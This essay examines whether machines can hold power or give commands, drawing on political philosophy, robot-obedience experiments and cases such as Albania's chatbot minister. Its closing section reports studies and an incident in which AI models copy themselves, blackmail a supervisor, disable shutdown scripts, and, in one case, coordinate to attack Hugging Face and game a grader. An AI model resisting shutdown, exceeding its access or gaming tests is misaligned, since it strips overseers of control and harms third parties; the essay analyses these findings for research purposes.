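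Arendt's definition of power would not support the case that machines can hold it either. She used the word for people's ability to act together, and thought that even a tyrant depends on the support of others. She thought only robot soldiers might one day let one person destroy whomever he pleased without that support. Even this would be a triumph of violence, which she distinguished from power.

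### Aims without an owner

The French philosopher Michel Foucault (1926–1984) denied that power is something anyone possesses. *Do Humans and Machines Dream of Resistance?* (Ayala, 2026) explains that he saw it as a relation that exists only when it is exercised and can be part of any social relationship, however small. Exercising power means acting on what other people might do, for instance by making some choices more likely.

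In the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976), Foucault argued that power relations have aims that don't come from any one person's decision. In schools, for example, teachers give grades to find out who needs help, parents reward good grades because they want their children to do well, and universities look at grades to save time on admissions. Together they get teenagers to organize their whole week around the next test. Everyone involved has a purpose, and the arrangement as a whole seems to have one too, but nobody designed it.

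In Foucault's account, nobody owns power, but it is still a relation between people. He held that power is exercised only over free subjects, who have several ways of acting open to them. He called what someone can do to things, such as use or destroy them, *capacity*. If one person could do absolutely anything to another, the other would have become a thing, and there would be no power relation. Machines are things on this account, so it gives no direct support to the claim that they can exercise power.

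Ayala objects that excluding machines from power relations is itself an exercise of power. He compares this exclusion to speciesism, or bias in favor of one's own species. People can distinguish humans from other animals without treating the animals worse, but a problem arises when they use the distinction to decide who counts. Ayala is also surprised that Foucault, who looked for the struggles behind other people's distinctions, did not look for the struggles behind his own.

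The comparison with speciesism doesn't fully support Ayala's argument, because a distinction can serve somebody's interests and still be accurate. People who object to speciesism usually point to something that animals share with us, such as suffering, so Ayala has to find something comparable in machines. He points out that generative AI produces more than its users ask for, and he regards this as a form of resistance. But a chatbot can produce more than it was asked for, such as an unwanted paragraph in a letter, without refusing the request.

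Foucault's account can also extend to machines in a simpler way. He described free subjects as having several possible ways of acting, which is close to List's test and includes no more about stakes than that test does. A machine that passed the test could therefore take part in power relations, unless Foucault meant to reserve them for human beings. He seems to have assumed that only humans could take part, but this does not follow from his description of freedom.

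### Domination by structures

Nineteenth-century American labor reformers complained that workers had to put themselves under a boss to earn a living, because a few people owned the land and the tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this implies that someone still looking for a job is already unfree. No particular employer has power over him yet, but he will have to submit to one.

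William Clare Roberts finds a broader version of this argument in Marx. A baker may want to use better flour or shorten her staff's hours, but she can't do either for long if her customers leave for a cheaper bakery. On Roberts's reading, market forces restrict her decisions much as a master would, and she can't reason with them.

Droughts restrict people's decisions too, but we would say that a drought dominates a farmer only as a figure of speech, because calling something domination is a complaint against other people. Markets and laws come from what people do, so it makes sense to complain about them. It also makes sense to complain about the program that keeps disabling cars after the bank has collapsed. Even if the program has no power over the driver, she lives under an arrangement that people made, and legislators could end that arrangement by banning the devices that make it work.

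Republicans such as Pettit reply that people dominate one another *through* structures, which merely supply the means. Rafeeq Hasan objects that this makes a slaveholder essentially the same as a robber with a gun, since each has an uncontrolled power to force someone to do what he says. Dorothea Gädeke thinks a robber may have only an opportunity to force someone to obey. If a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slaveholder, he can force the slaveholder to obey for a few minutes, but the law still protects the slaveholder's property and treats the fugitive as part of it.

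By Gädeke's standard, an AI agent that emptied a woman's bank account would dominate her only if laws or customs also gave her an inferior standing, however helpless she was. A machine whose decisions officials always accepted over the objections of the people concerned would more plausibly dominate those people. It doesn't matter in either case whether the machine gains anything.

Structural accounts can explain what is wrong when nobody is to blame, but they need a limit on what counts as domination. Otherwise, any arrangement that limits people's choices would dominate them, even a bus timetable. Gädeke can avoid this result because she ties domination to unequal status. Lazar prefers to reserve the word "power" for relations between agents. He accepts that social structures often determine who has power over whom, but he thinks we can describe the structures' effects on people's prospects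 in other terms.

### Speed bumps and chatbots

The French sociologist Bruno Latour (1947–2022) treated objects as participants in social life. A speed bump does some of a policeman's work by slowing drivers down, and Latour thought sociologists should describe what it contributes without deciding in advance that only people act. He also refused to use power as an explanation. Saying that a general won because he was powerful explains nothing, since his power consists of what soldiers, maps, roads and rifles did.

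*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in the journal *Thesis Eleven*, follows Latour and argues that non-human actors can also *seek* power. They do so when they tend to extend their activities in ways that would increase their ability to act or their control over others. In the article's main example, a chatbot that flatters people and remembers what they told it keeps them coming back, which provides more data. Developers use that data, along with more computing power, to improve chatbots. The article counts this as seeking power without attributing a mind or a motive to the chatbot.

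This definition of seeking power is easy to meet. *From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* extends the idea to missiles, tanks and draft laws, and ivy spreading over a wall would probably qualify too. Unlike an agent that plans, which will look for another source of money if someone blocks its account, a tank does not look for another way to get more tanks built. People in defense ministries and arms companies do that. We can use the definition to identify features that help a product spread, but not to determine whether the product would resist if its makers decided to withdraw it.

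Fjelland argues that computers may rule the world without general intelligence, because what technology does to us matters as much as what it can do. He doesn't mean that machines will literally take over, and his argument doesn't require them to plan.

Bales mentions the related possibility that AI might make the world so complex that people can no longer understand it well enough to shape it. Suppose a town's doctors have relied on diagnostic software for so long that they can't manage without it. The town then depends on the software, however limited it is. But saying that the software rules the town is odd, and who can raise the software's price may be a more important question.

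### The people who own the machines

Talk of powerful machines, or of power that nobody holds, can hide the people who own and deploy the systems. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some health authorities wanted to use phone apps to find people who had been near someone infected. To work properly on most phones, the apps had to use a system that Apple and Google had developed. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but could not support human contact tracers. Lazar argues that public health authorities should have made this choice. Saying that the phones made it, or that nobody did, would leave out the fact that Apple and Google did.

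Stories about machines seizing power can also affect who has power now. Bareis and Ackerl write that the narrative of catastrophic AI already influences policy decisions and can lock governments into a political course. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted a statement, signed by many AI developers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The developers' involvement is a good reason to ask who benefits when politicians treat a company's product as an independent agent, though it doesn't make the warning false.

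Owners clearly hold the power when they can control what the system does, as they can with the speed camera and the recommender. The shift agent's owner had a stake in what happened, since it wanted profits and may have lost money that morning, but this stake gave it no power to decide which drivers would lose their pay. If owners hold power over the people their machines affect, they hold it because they control the machines, and having a stake in the result is not enough.

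Owners may still be responsible for what they can't control. A farmer who lets a bull loose in a market should pay for the damage, although he can't choose which stalls it knocks over. The delivery company may likewise owe the drivers a day's wages even though it couldn't have stopped the agent in time.

The accounts of power lead to different conclusions about workers in some warehouses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "algo-bosses", programs that assign work, set targets, and can cut the hours of workers who miss those targets, or fire them. The workers usually have no way to contest these decisions. If power requires a stake, the owners hold it, so the workers know whom to strike against, but this view ignores anything the owners can't stop. Lazar's conditions take account of that, but applying them requires facts about the software that the workers may never learn. A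 structural account can explain why workers who quit may only end up in a similar warehouse, but it doesn't identify who should restore their hours. Latour would include the scanners and conveyor belts in the description, but he gives the workers no particular reason to direct their complaints at the owner rather than the equipment.

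## Whether machines can command and people obey them

Warehouse workers already take instructions from programs and usually carry them out. Weber defines rule only by how likely people are to obey commands, so these programs may meet his definition if their instructions are commands. Someone who thinks a ruler needs a stake can say that the instructions aren't commands, because a command comes from somebody who wants obedience.

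### What makes something a command

A cargo ship might stop at the same place outside a harbor for any of four reasons. If the harbor office radios "Wait outside" and the captain waits because the office told him to, he is obeying a command. If he waits only to avoid a $5,000 fine, he is yielding to a threat. If the office says it would be wise to wait because there is fog in the channel, and he waits because of the fog, he is following advice. If he waits because there is a chain across the entrance, he is adjusting to an obstacle.

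The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1907–1992) started from Hobbes's idea that the commander's will is supposed to be reason enough. Hart argued that the commander intends the hearer to treat the utterance itself as a reason to act. This reason is *content-independent*, which means that it doesn't depend on what is ordered. Whether the office tells the captain to wait, turn around or hoist a flag, he is supposed to treat the order as a reason to do it. The reason is also *peremptory*, which means that the captain is supposed to act on it instead of weighing up for himself whether to go in.

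Joseph Raz (1939–2022), a student of Hart's, described an order as a reason to do something combined with a reason not to act on certain other considerations. The order to wait excludes the captain's wish to be home for dinner, but not a fire on his ship. He can sail in because of the fire and still have taken the order seriously.

Neither account requires, as Hobbes did, that the commander benefit from being obeyed, but both require a command to do more than affect the hearer. An automatic barrier can block a ship, a navigation app can advise its captain, and a program that issues fines can threaten him, even though none of them has anything at stake. The dispute is over whether a machine can also give him an order.

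### Whether the speaker has to mean it

The garrison that held its post because it took a clerk's handwriting exercise for an order was obeying by mistake. If the soldiers had learned what the page was, they could have left without disobeying anyone. This suggests that a command needs something on the speaker's side, not only a hearer who takes the words as an order.

The captain would go on waiting even if he learned that the message came from software the harbor authority uses to assign berths, and that no person read it before it went out. He would want to know whether the authority had put the software in charge of berths. He wouldn't ask whether the software minds if he comes in, just as he wouldn't ask what a human dispatcher was thinking about.

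The simplest explanation is that the message is a command because the authority intends captains to treat whatever the software sends as binding, just as a parliament intends people to obey regulations that a ministry has not yet written. On this explanation, the commands are the authority's, and the software delivers them.

The software might also have an intention of its own, in the thin sense in which List attributes goals to machines. If the captain doesn't answer, it repeats the message in simpler words or tries another channel, and it withdraws the order when a berth becomes free. It would also have to expect him to wait *because* it told him to; otherwise it would only be trying to control the ship's movement. A program built on a language model could do all this.

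The software doesn't care what the captain does, but that doesn't show that it only imitates an intention. The bored market inspector didn't care whether the stalls closed, and he still intended them to. A better defense of the stake requirement is again that someone further up wants the result, in this case the harbor authority. This defense weakens as the authority becomes less able to correct what the software does.

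### Raz's test for legitimate authority

People can obey someone who has no right to command them. By Raz's test, a commander normally has that right, or legitimate authority, over people if they are likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to them by following the commander's instructions than by trying to work out for themselves what those reasons require.

Suppose captains who decide for themselves when to enter the harbor have an accident once in 200 approaches, and those who follow the office's instructions once in 2,000. The office then has a strong claim to authority over when ships enter. Its instructions should rest on reasons the captains already have, such as the safety of the ship and its crew. The captains must also follow them in place of their own judgment, because a captain who obeys only when he agrees will keep making most of his old mistakes. Raz compared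 this to arbitration, which is pointless if the two sides keep arguing the merits after the arbitrator has decided.

The test has no condition about what the commander has to gain or lose. A machine could pass it, and an office whose staff owned shares in one of the shipping lines might fail it.

Two other parts of Raz's theory limit the authority machines could have. He held that an instruction can bind people only if it is, or is at least presented as, someone's view of how they ought to act. A tide gauge has no view on what the captain ought to do, though it may be a better guide than any official. Berth software might have such a view only in a thin sense, but its messages meet Raz's condition because the harbor authority presents them as its own view. Raz also made an exception for matters in which it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Neither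 a program nor a human matchmaker would gain authority over whom people marry just by picking better spouses than people pick for themselves.

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) defines governing as settling on, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. Lazar argues that even power that serves justified aims needs legitimate procedures and proper authority, and that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to find out that it has them. So the powerful must be able to explain their decisions. Berth software with a good accident record might pass Raz's test but fail Lazar's if nobody could explain it. But a party with no stake in the decision could also give the explanation Lazar requires.

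### Obeying a robot

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many people would give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues kept the pressure to obey but replaced the shocks with a boring task, renaming computer files from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes. Participants who tried to stop heard up to four prods, beginning with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue."

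In one experiment, an experimenter told participants to rename files. For half of them the experimenter was an actor in a lab coat, and for the other half it was a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimeters tall with a childlike voice. The researchers told everyone three times, once in writing, that they could leave whenever they liked. The World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014), by two of the researchers, reports that 86% of those with the human experimenter obeyed to the end, compared with 46% of those with the robot. People argued with the robot and offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken, although they had kept renaming files.

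A hidden operator in the next room controlled what the robot said and did, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The participants didn't know this, but they knew that people had set up the experiment, because the researchers had told them they were helping the engineering department test a new robot. The researchers noted that participants may attribute the robot's authority to a person.

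In a follow-up, *Please continue, we need more data*, Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016) varied the machine's body and whether it seemed to act on its own. A disc-shaped robot got 38% of participants to continue, and a computer server with lights and a voice got 50%. The researchers found no effect of either factor, and suggested that whether people see the machine as an authority may matter more. If people obeyed only what seemed to care about the result, the server should have persuaded fewer of them to continue than the robot with a face did.

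The highest rate of obedience came from a version of Milgram's own experiment. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) had a professor order 20 people, and a robot order another 20, to press ten buttons in turn, which seemed to give someone in the next room increasingly strong shocks. Eighteen people in each group pressed all ten. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth buttons, and both who refused the robot stopped at the eighth. With only 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. And since nearly everyone obeyed the professor, it could hardly have shown the robot to be more effective.

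A later study using the boring task again found less obedience to the robot, but the gap was smaller than in the first study. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) found that 63% of participants obeyed a Pepper robot and 75% obeyed a human. Participants also worked more slowly for the robot, even while obeying it. According to SWPS University, where the study took place, people took an average of 82 seconds per file under the robot and 23 under the human, and got through 224 files instead of 355.

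In two further studies, people looked for enemy vehicles in blurry radar images while a coach urged them to keep practicing. In the first, from *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021), the coach was a woman, a Nao robot or a modified Roomba, either in the room or on live video. The researchers excluded participants who recognized Milgram's prompts, along with some others, which left 60 people, ten in each condition. The second study repeated the test with people from a strict chain-of-command culture. In both, people went along with a robot for up to 11 minutes and with a human for longer.

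*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* describes the robots as having delegated authority, which a superior grants to a subordinate. Delegated authority also best describes what happened in the other laboratories. If a researcher had come in and told the participants to ignore the robot, they would surely have stopped renaming files. They obeyed the robot only because they took it to speak for the people running the experiment.

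But the actor in the lab coat had also borrowed his authority and was following a script. The story about collecting data was false, so nobody needed the renamed files, and a real stake in them cannot explain why 86% of people obeyed him. Perhaps they found it ruder to walk out on a man who seemed to want their help. If so, what a commander appears to care about affects how many people obey, and a machine that appeared to care might get more obedience without caring.

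In *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, Agrawal and Williams tested obedience to a robot outside the laboratory. They stationed a large PR2 robot at the exit of a building, where it used gestures and changes in its tone of voice to tell people what to do. About 60% of them did what it said, though nobody had told them that it had any authority. They may have assumed that the building's managers had put it there, or they may have found it easier to use another door, as they would with any obstacle.

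Giving a robot authority can also reduce its influence. In an experiment reported by University of Toronto Engineering, 32 volunteers did memory and attention tasks with help from a Pepper robot. For some the robot was the experimenter, and for others it was more like a colleague. It was better at changing people's answers as a colleague. An adviser can thus have more influence than a commander, which is a reason not to measure a machine's power by how many orders it gives.

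### Orders from an app

People in these experiments could leave without losing anything, but someone who works under a program usually can't. Uber's software offers a driver a trip and gives her a few seconds to accept it. This is formally an offer, but Uber has warned or suspended drivers who turned down or cancelled too many trips. A driver who accepts because she is afraid of losing access to the app is yielding to a threat.

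A driver may also treat the software as an obstacle to get around. Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson found that some drivers log off at the same time so that the software registers a shortage of cars and raises the fare. This is closer to a farmer diverting a river with a ditch than to obedience.

Warehouse scanners give something much more like orders. The scanner shows a worker which shelf to go to next, and she goes without knowing why that item comes before another. The instruction would work the same way for any shelf, and it leaves her nothing to weigh up. In a labor dispute over a Baltimore warehouse, a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The letter, which The Verge published in 2019, showed that hundreds of workers had lost their jobs there in about a year for working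 too slowly. Amazon said that supervisors could override the system.

The managers who chose the target rate ruled the warehouse, because they decided how fast people had to work and what would happen to those who didn't keep up. But on a given morning, no manager needed to want a particular woman to go to a particular shelf, or even to know that she worked there.

Whether a person can overrule a program also depends on whether anyone really tries. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court found that for some of the drivers this review was little more than symbolic. If an employee approves whatever the program recommends, the program in practice makes the decision, even though the employee has the authority to stop it.

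The person who sets the rule may also be far removed from those who apply it. Many American courts use a program called COMPAS to help decide whether to hold defendants before trial. Lazar points out that the chief executive of the company that makes it can change decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness. Defendants probably don't think of him as giving orders, and the judges are not obeying him.

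### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot called Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence and gave it a role in awarding public contracts. Since January it had helped people use e-Albania, the state's online portal. As parliament approved the cabinet, screens showed a prerecorded video of Diella's avatar. According to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026), the avatar said that it had no personal ambitions or interests and promised decisions free of favoritism and corruption. The government was thus recommending Diella for its lack of interests, which according to the stake argument disqualifies a machine from ruling.

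Diella's legal status as a minister was doubtful from the start. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explains that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18. Observers therefore regarded the appointment as symbolic. President Bajram Begaj endorsed the new cabinet, but India TV reported that he would not confirm that Diella was legally a minister.

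Diella has no ministry, staff or budget. AKSHI, the state agency for information technology, built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and runs it. A year after Diella's appointment, journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that its role in public tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished.

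Thirty-nine members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned Diella, the virtual minister. The court rejected the petition in a decision dated October 8, 2026, and announced on November 9, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). It reasoned that these provisions had legal effects only for the prime minister and created no new powers or institutions by themselves. It described Diella as a program that officials use to process procurement data, with no legal capacity and no ability to act independently. The rules on who may be a minister therefore didn't apply to it. Two judges dissented, saying the provisions were unconstitutional.

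So Diella kept its title because it isn't legally a minister. The ruling leaves open whether it could have power over companies that bid for contracts. If officials came to accept its scores without checking them, those scores might determine whether a company wins a contract.

Rama, who created Diella's post, and AKSHI, which controls its software, can overrule it. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in November 2026 the avatar presented a procurement reform in another video and said that the prime minister had asked it to be there. Rama has described Diella as a servant that takes on part of the work, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Rama*.

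The people behind the software have interests even if Diella has none. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director in a case about rigged tenders, and accuse people in charge of the agency of steering contracts worth tens of millions of euros to a criminal group, allegedly for bribes. Nothing so far suggests that anyone used Diella for this. But if a program did award contracts, anyone who wanted to win one through bribery would have a reason to approach the program's operators.

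It is less clear who is liable. ABC Color reports that the government never named anyone legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and that the opposition also took this question to the Constitutional Court. Under the ruling, Diella can't be liable itself, because it has no legal capacity. DW reports that Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the avatar uses, sued the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama, but not Diella, over her personal data.

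### Candidates and directors

In 2024, two candidates offered to let a machine make their decisions, and both lost. In the British general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion with a chatbot version of himself called AI Steve. Voters could discuss policies with it, and Endacott promised to vote in Parliament as local people decided through the system. In Cheyenne, Wyoming, Victor Miller ran for mayor and promised to follow the decisions of a chatbot called VIC.

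In each case the man was the legal candidate. Wyoming's secretary of state objected that only a qualified voter could run for office, and officials in Cheyenne put Miller's own name on the ballot. He would have signed the city's documents and been answerable for them. He could also have ignored VIC whenever he liked, so it would have had only the power a trusted adviser has over a weak king. OpenAI, whose technology VIC ran on, could overrule it too, and the company took action against the campaign's use of that technology because its rules forbid political campaigning.

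Company boards have tried something similar. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, an investment firm in Hong Kong, announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board. The human directors agreed not to make an investment unless the program supported it. In effect, they gave it a veto that they could take back. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC appointed an AI system as a non-voting observer on its board. Many legal systems would not allow much more. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person, and Britain requires every company to have at least one director who is.

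*Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assumes that people will stay in charge. Human directors decide whether a company uses AI, and they must make sure its AI agents do what they are supposed to. Although the article describes AI as non-sentient, it also considers whether an AI agent could be a stakeholder in the company. A common definition of a stakeholder is any group or individual that can affect a company's objectives or is affected by them. Some legal systems already count the environment as a stakeholder. The article suggests that an AI agent's interest would be to serve the company by doing its tasks well.

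This sense of "stake" is so weak that even a delivery van would have one. If the agent's only interest is in doing its job, it can hardly have a complaint that its owners don't share. Being a stakeholder also doesn't qualify anyone for the board, since customers are stakeholders too and companies don't usually let them give orders to the staff.

The most radical proposal, from the American legal scholar Shawn Bayern, does without directors. He has argued that existing law might already let someone form a limited liability company, write an agreement that the company will do whatever a certain program decides, and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for some months. If it did work, the program could hire a night watchman and tell him which doors to lock.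 The contract would be in the company's name, and the company would pay for any damage with its own money. The watchman could sue for unpaid wages, but the company would have no person he could ask whether he really had to lock the doors.

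## What the behaviour of AI agents shows about wanting power

A program could give orders to a night watchman without wanting power over him, so we can't conclude that machines seek power just because people obey them. Most of the evidence on whether machines seek power comes from experiments in which researchers tell a language model that someone is about to replace it or switch it off. Some models have responded by copying files, threatening a supervisor or disabling the shutdown program.

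A model's resistance to being shut down has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a stake in its own survival, meaning that it minds being shut down. It may only have a goal, and resist because it can't reach that goal once it is off. Or it may have neither, and produce the kind of text that usually follows such a prompt. To choose between them, we need to know what goal the researchers supplied and what the model did without it.

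Almost all of these experiments test whether a system wants to survive, which is different from wanting power. A system that seeks power has a reason to stay on, because it has no power when it is off. But a patient can fight for his life without wanting to govern anyone, and a model might resist deletion only to keep running, without seeking influence over anything else.

### The goals in the prompts

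Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published one of the best-known experiments in December 2024. Nautilus reports that the researchers told a model that its goal was to promote renewable energy around the world, that it must achieve this "at all cost", and that nothing else mattered. The model then read a made-up company email saying that the company no longer cared about renewable energy and was going to shut the model down. The email also explained how the model might copy itself to another server. In some runs the model tried to make the copy.

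Hinton told a version of this story in a lecture in July 2025, as evidence that the chatbot "really doesn't want to be shut down". He left out the instructions, which had given the model a reason to keep running even if it didn't mind being shut down. When Apollo gave models a goal without urging them to pursue it at all costs, they schemed like this only in rare cases.

Nautilus found a similar omission in a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari has told on television. He said that GPT-4 hired a worker on Taskrabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps robots out, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. He left out that researchers had told GPT-4 to hire someone, given it an account and a false name, and reminded it of the plan when it lost track. GPT-4 came up with the lie about its eyesight, but the researchers had given it the goal that the lie served.

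*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave its own model, Claude 4, access to fictional emails. The emails let Claude work out that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and that he was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers had arranged the story so that the model's only options were to blackmail him or accept being replaced.

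Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. In some versions, the prompt told the model to promote American industry, and the emails said that the company was changing direction, so the replacement would defeat the model's goal. In others, the model learned only that it would be replaced, with no conflict over goals. Some models resorted to blackmail even then. Of all the results, this one gives the most support to the idea that the models had something at stake, because the prompt supplied no goal that the replacement would obviously defeat. But the models had also learned in training to be useful assistants, and a model can't assist anyone after it is replaced. The emails also put the means of blackmail right next to the threat, as the plot of a thriller would.

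*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) treats such behavior as a side effect of pursuing a goal competently, not a sign of a will to survive. It adds that Anthropic has not seen the blackmail happen in practice.

### A shutdown in the middle of a math test

In a more mundane set of experiments by Palisade Research, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would start a shutdown script. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time, meaning they managed to answer later questions anyway.

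The goal was to finish the problems, and nothing in the prompt suggested that the shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. When the researchers told the models to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when they added that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, and to 2% when they said that the shutdown took priority over literally any other instruction. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues that a safe superintelligence must not care about its own survival, cites a rate as high as 97% in Palisade's tests despite explicit instructions not to interfere. The rates depend heavily on how the researchers phrase and place the instructions.

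Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the test in 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Pro under a stricter standard, counting the model as compliant only if it ran the command immediately. With no advance warning, Gemini complied 7% of the time. When the prompt warned that a shutdown might come and told Gemini to allow it, Gemini complied 84% of the time. In the remaining cases, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it had to finish its task, or at least save its progress.

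The researchers then told the model that the shutdown took priority over everything else, and to keep running the command. Gemini complied in all 1,000 trials. It also complied in all 1,000 when they told it they would wipe it and replace it with a newer model. Under the same instructions, o3 and the smaller o4-mini also stopped resisting. When the researchers went back to the original wording but sent the shutdown message only after each model had submitted its answers, all three complied every time.

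Gemini seems to have kept working after the shutdown message more because it did not understand that the message applied to it than because it was trying to avoid being shut down. In a third of the trials in which it failed to comply without a warning, it raised the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. Google DeepMind concluded that these tests are weak evidence of whether a model values its own survival, since small changes in the instructions have such large effects. The company did not rule out a mild preference for survival, and it found that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than its own.

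One reader replied that this missed the point, because a model that works out that staying on would help with its task is reasoning exactly as the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. The reader added that a clear instruction may stop the model only because, for now, it gives instructions more weight. One of the researchers answered that "I must finish this task, and shutdown would stop me" is narrower than a general tendency to preserve oneself, and was enough to explain everything they saw. The reader denied that the difference was deep, because a model that had the narrow thought about many tasks would behave as if it had the general tendency.

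Both can be right about the danger, but the difference matters for the stake argument. A model that has the narrow thought about each task will often resist shutdown, but will still stop without resisting when a task is done. Palisade's researchers have said that a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behavior, and that they never claimed to have found a general wish to survive.

### What different explanations predict

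Hinton thinks a model will derive a wish to survive from any goal people give it. Mitchell told Nautilus that models' apparent self-preservation instinct is an illusion, and that people fall for it because language models use words so effectively. People don't worry that Sora, a video generator, is preventing anyone from shutting it off before it finishes a video.

Her comparison is a good reminder of how much fluent language influences us, but it isn't quite fair, because Sora can't interfere with its own shutdown, whereas some models in the shutdown tests tried to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Even if people only imagined a desire behind these actions, we still need to explain why the models took them.

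Another explanation is that the models are continuing a familiar story. Companies train them on human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight for their lives. Nautilus compares chatbots to improvisers who accept whatever premise their partner offers. When a prompt describes a doomed machine and a supervisor with a secret, a model may just be writing what usually comes next in such a story.

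These explanations lead to different predictions, which the table sets beside those of a real concern for survival.

| Explanation | The task is already finished | Only the wording changes | Deletion replaces a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival is a means to a goal (Hinton) | Resistance stops | Little change, unless the priorities change too | Little change, unless the task suffers more |
| Fluent language creates an illusion (Mitchell) | The output follows the prompt | The output may change a lot | The output may sound more desperate |
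| The model continues a story | Resistance continues if the plot calls for it | Resistance may change a lot | Resistance grows with the drama |
| The model minds being shut down | Resistance continues | Little change | Resistance grows |

Google DeepMind's results fit Hinton's explanation best. Models did not resist shutdown when the task was finished or clearly mattered less than the shutdown, and the threat of being wiped made no difference. A model that cared about its own survival should have resisted in those cases. So should a model acting out a story about rebellion, since being wiped and replaced makes a better story than having a computer turned off. Either of these explanations fits the blackmail that occurred without a conflict of goals better than Hinton's does. The two results can have different explanations, because a model may treat a math test as a task and a set of scandalous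 emails as a story.

*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested the effect of adding a sentence to the prompt that stressed the model's mission, its intrinsic value or the importance of long-term interests. Each addition led every model tested to make more risky choices. Hinton's explanation accounts for the effect of stressing the mission, but not for the effect of praising the model's own value, which gives it no new reason to survive for the sake of the task. The praise either strengthened a concern that was already there or gave the model a character to play.

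Training can also give a model such a character. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers trained models on single exchanges in which an assistant argued against being shut down or replaced, because this would destroy accumulated context, working relationships and unfinished work. They then tested the models in 36 longer scenarios and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly each one tried to preserve itself. In a conversation that scored 8, the model argued plainly for its survival but did not refuse or deceive anyone.

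When a model's trainers wrote its plea for survival, the plea is therefore weak evidence that the model wishes to survive. It isn't evidence against such a wish either, since people also pick up many of their concerns from others. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes an experiment in which a very small model chose between the words KEEP and STOP in imagined shutdowns. The researchers tried to shift its answers toward STOP by adjusting its internal activity. The paper calls KEEP a shutdown-avoiding response and says that choosing it does not show a motive or an intention.

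### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The largest case so far happened outside any shutdown test, in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on breaking into software. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did and the reasons they gave. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to fool the program they thought would grade them.

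Of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak, 97 wanted information about the grading program or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. METR used AI models to classify the motives and had no time to check the results carefully. The agents sought power in an ordinary sense, since 66 of the 100 also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. They had something like a chain of command, in which one agent sent out hundreds of assignments and others accepted them or passed parts of them on.

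But the agents seem to have wanted access to get a result. METR found that they thought a great deal about fooling the grader and getting past automatic security checks, and only rarely about hiding from people. That would be an odd priority for machines trying to escape human control. They had already worked out the secret codes that would have earned them full marks, but held them back because they believed the grader would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI wasn't using a grader of that kind.

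Some agents gave up their own runs to help the others. One was allowed to try a risky experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead. This is weak evidence against a survival instinct, because the agent believed it had already spoiled its own chances and so had little left to lose in its task. About 95% of the agents were also copies of a single model, which would still exist after any one of them stopped. Their sacrifices therefore don't show how the model would respond to its own deletion.

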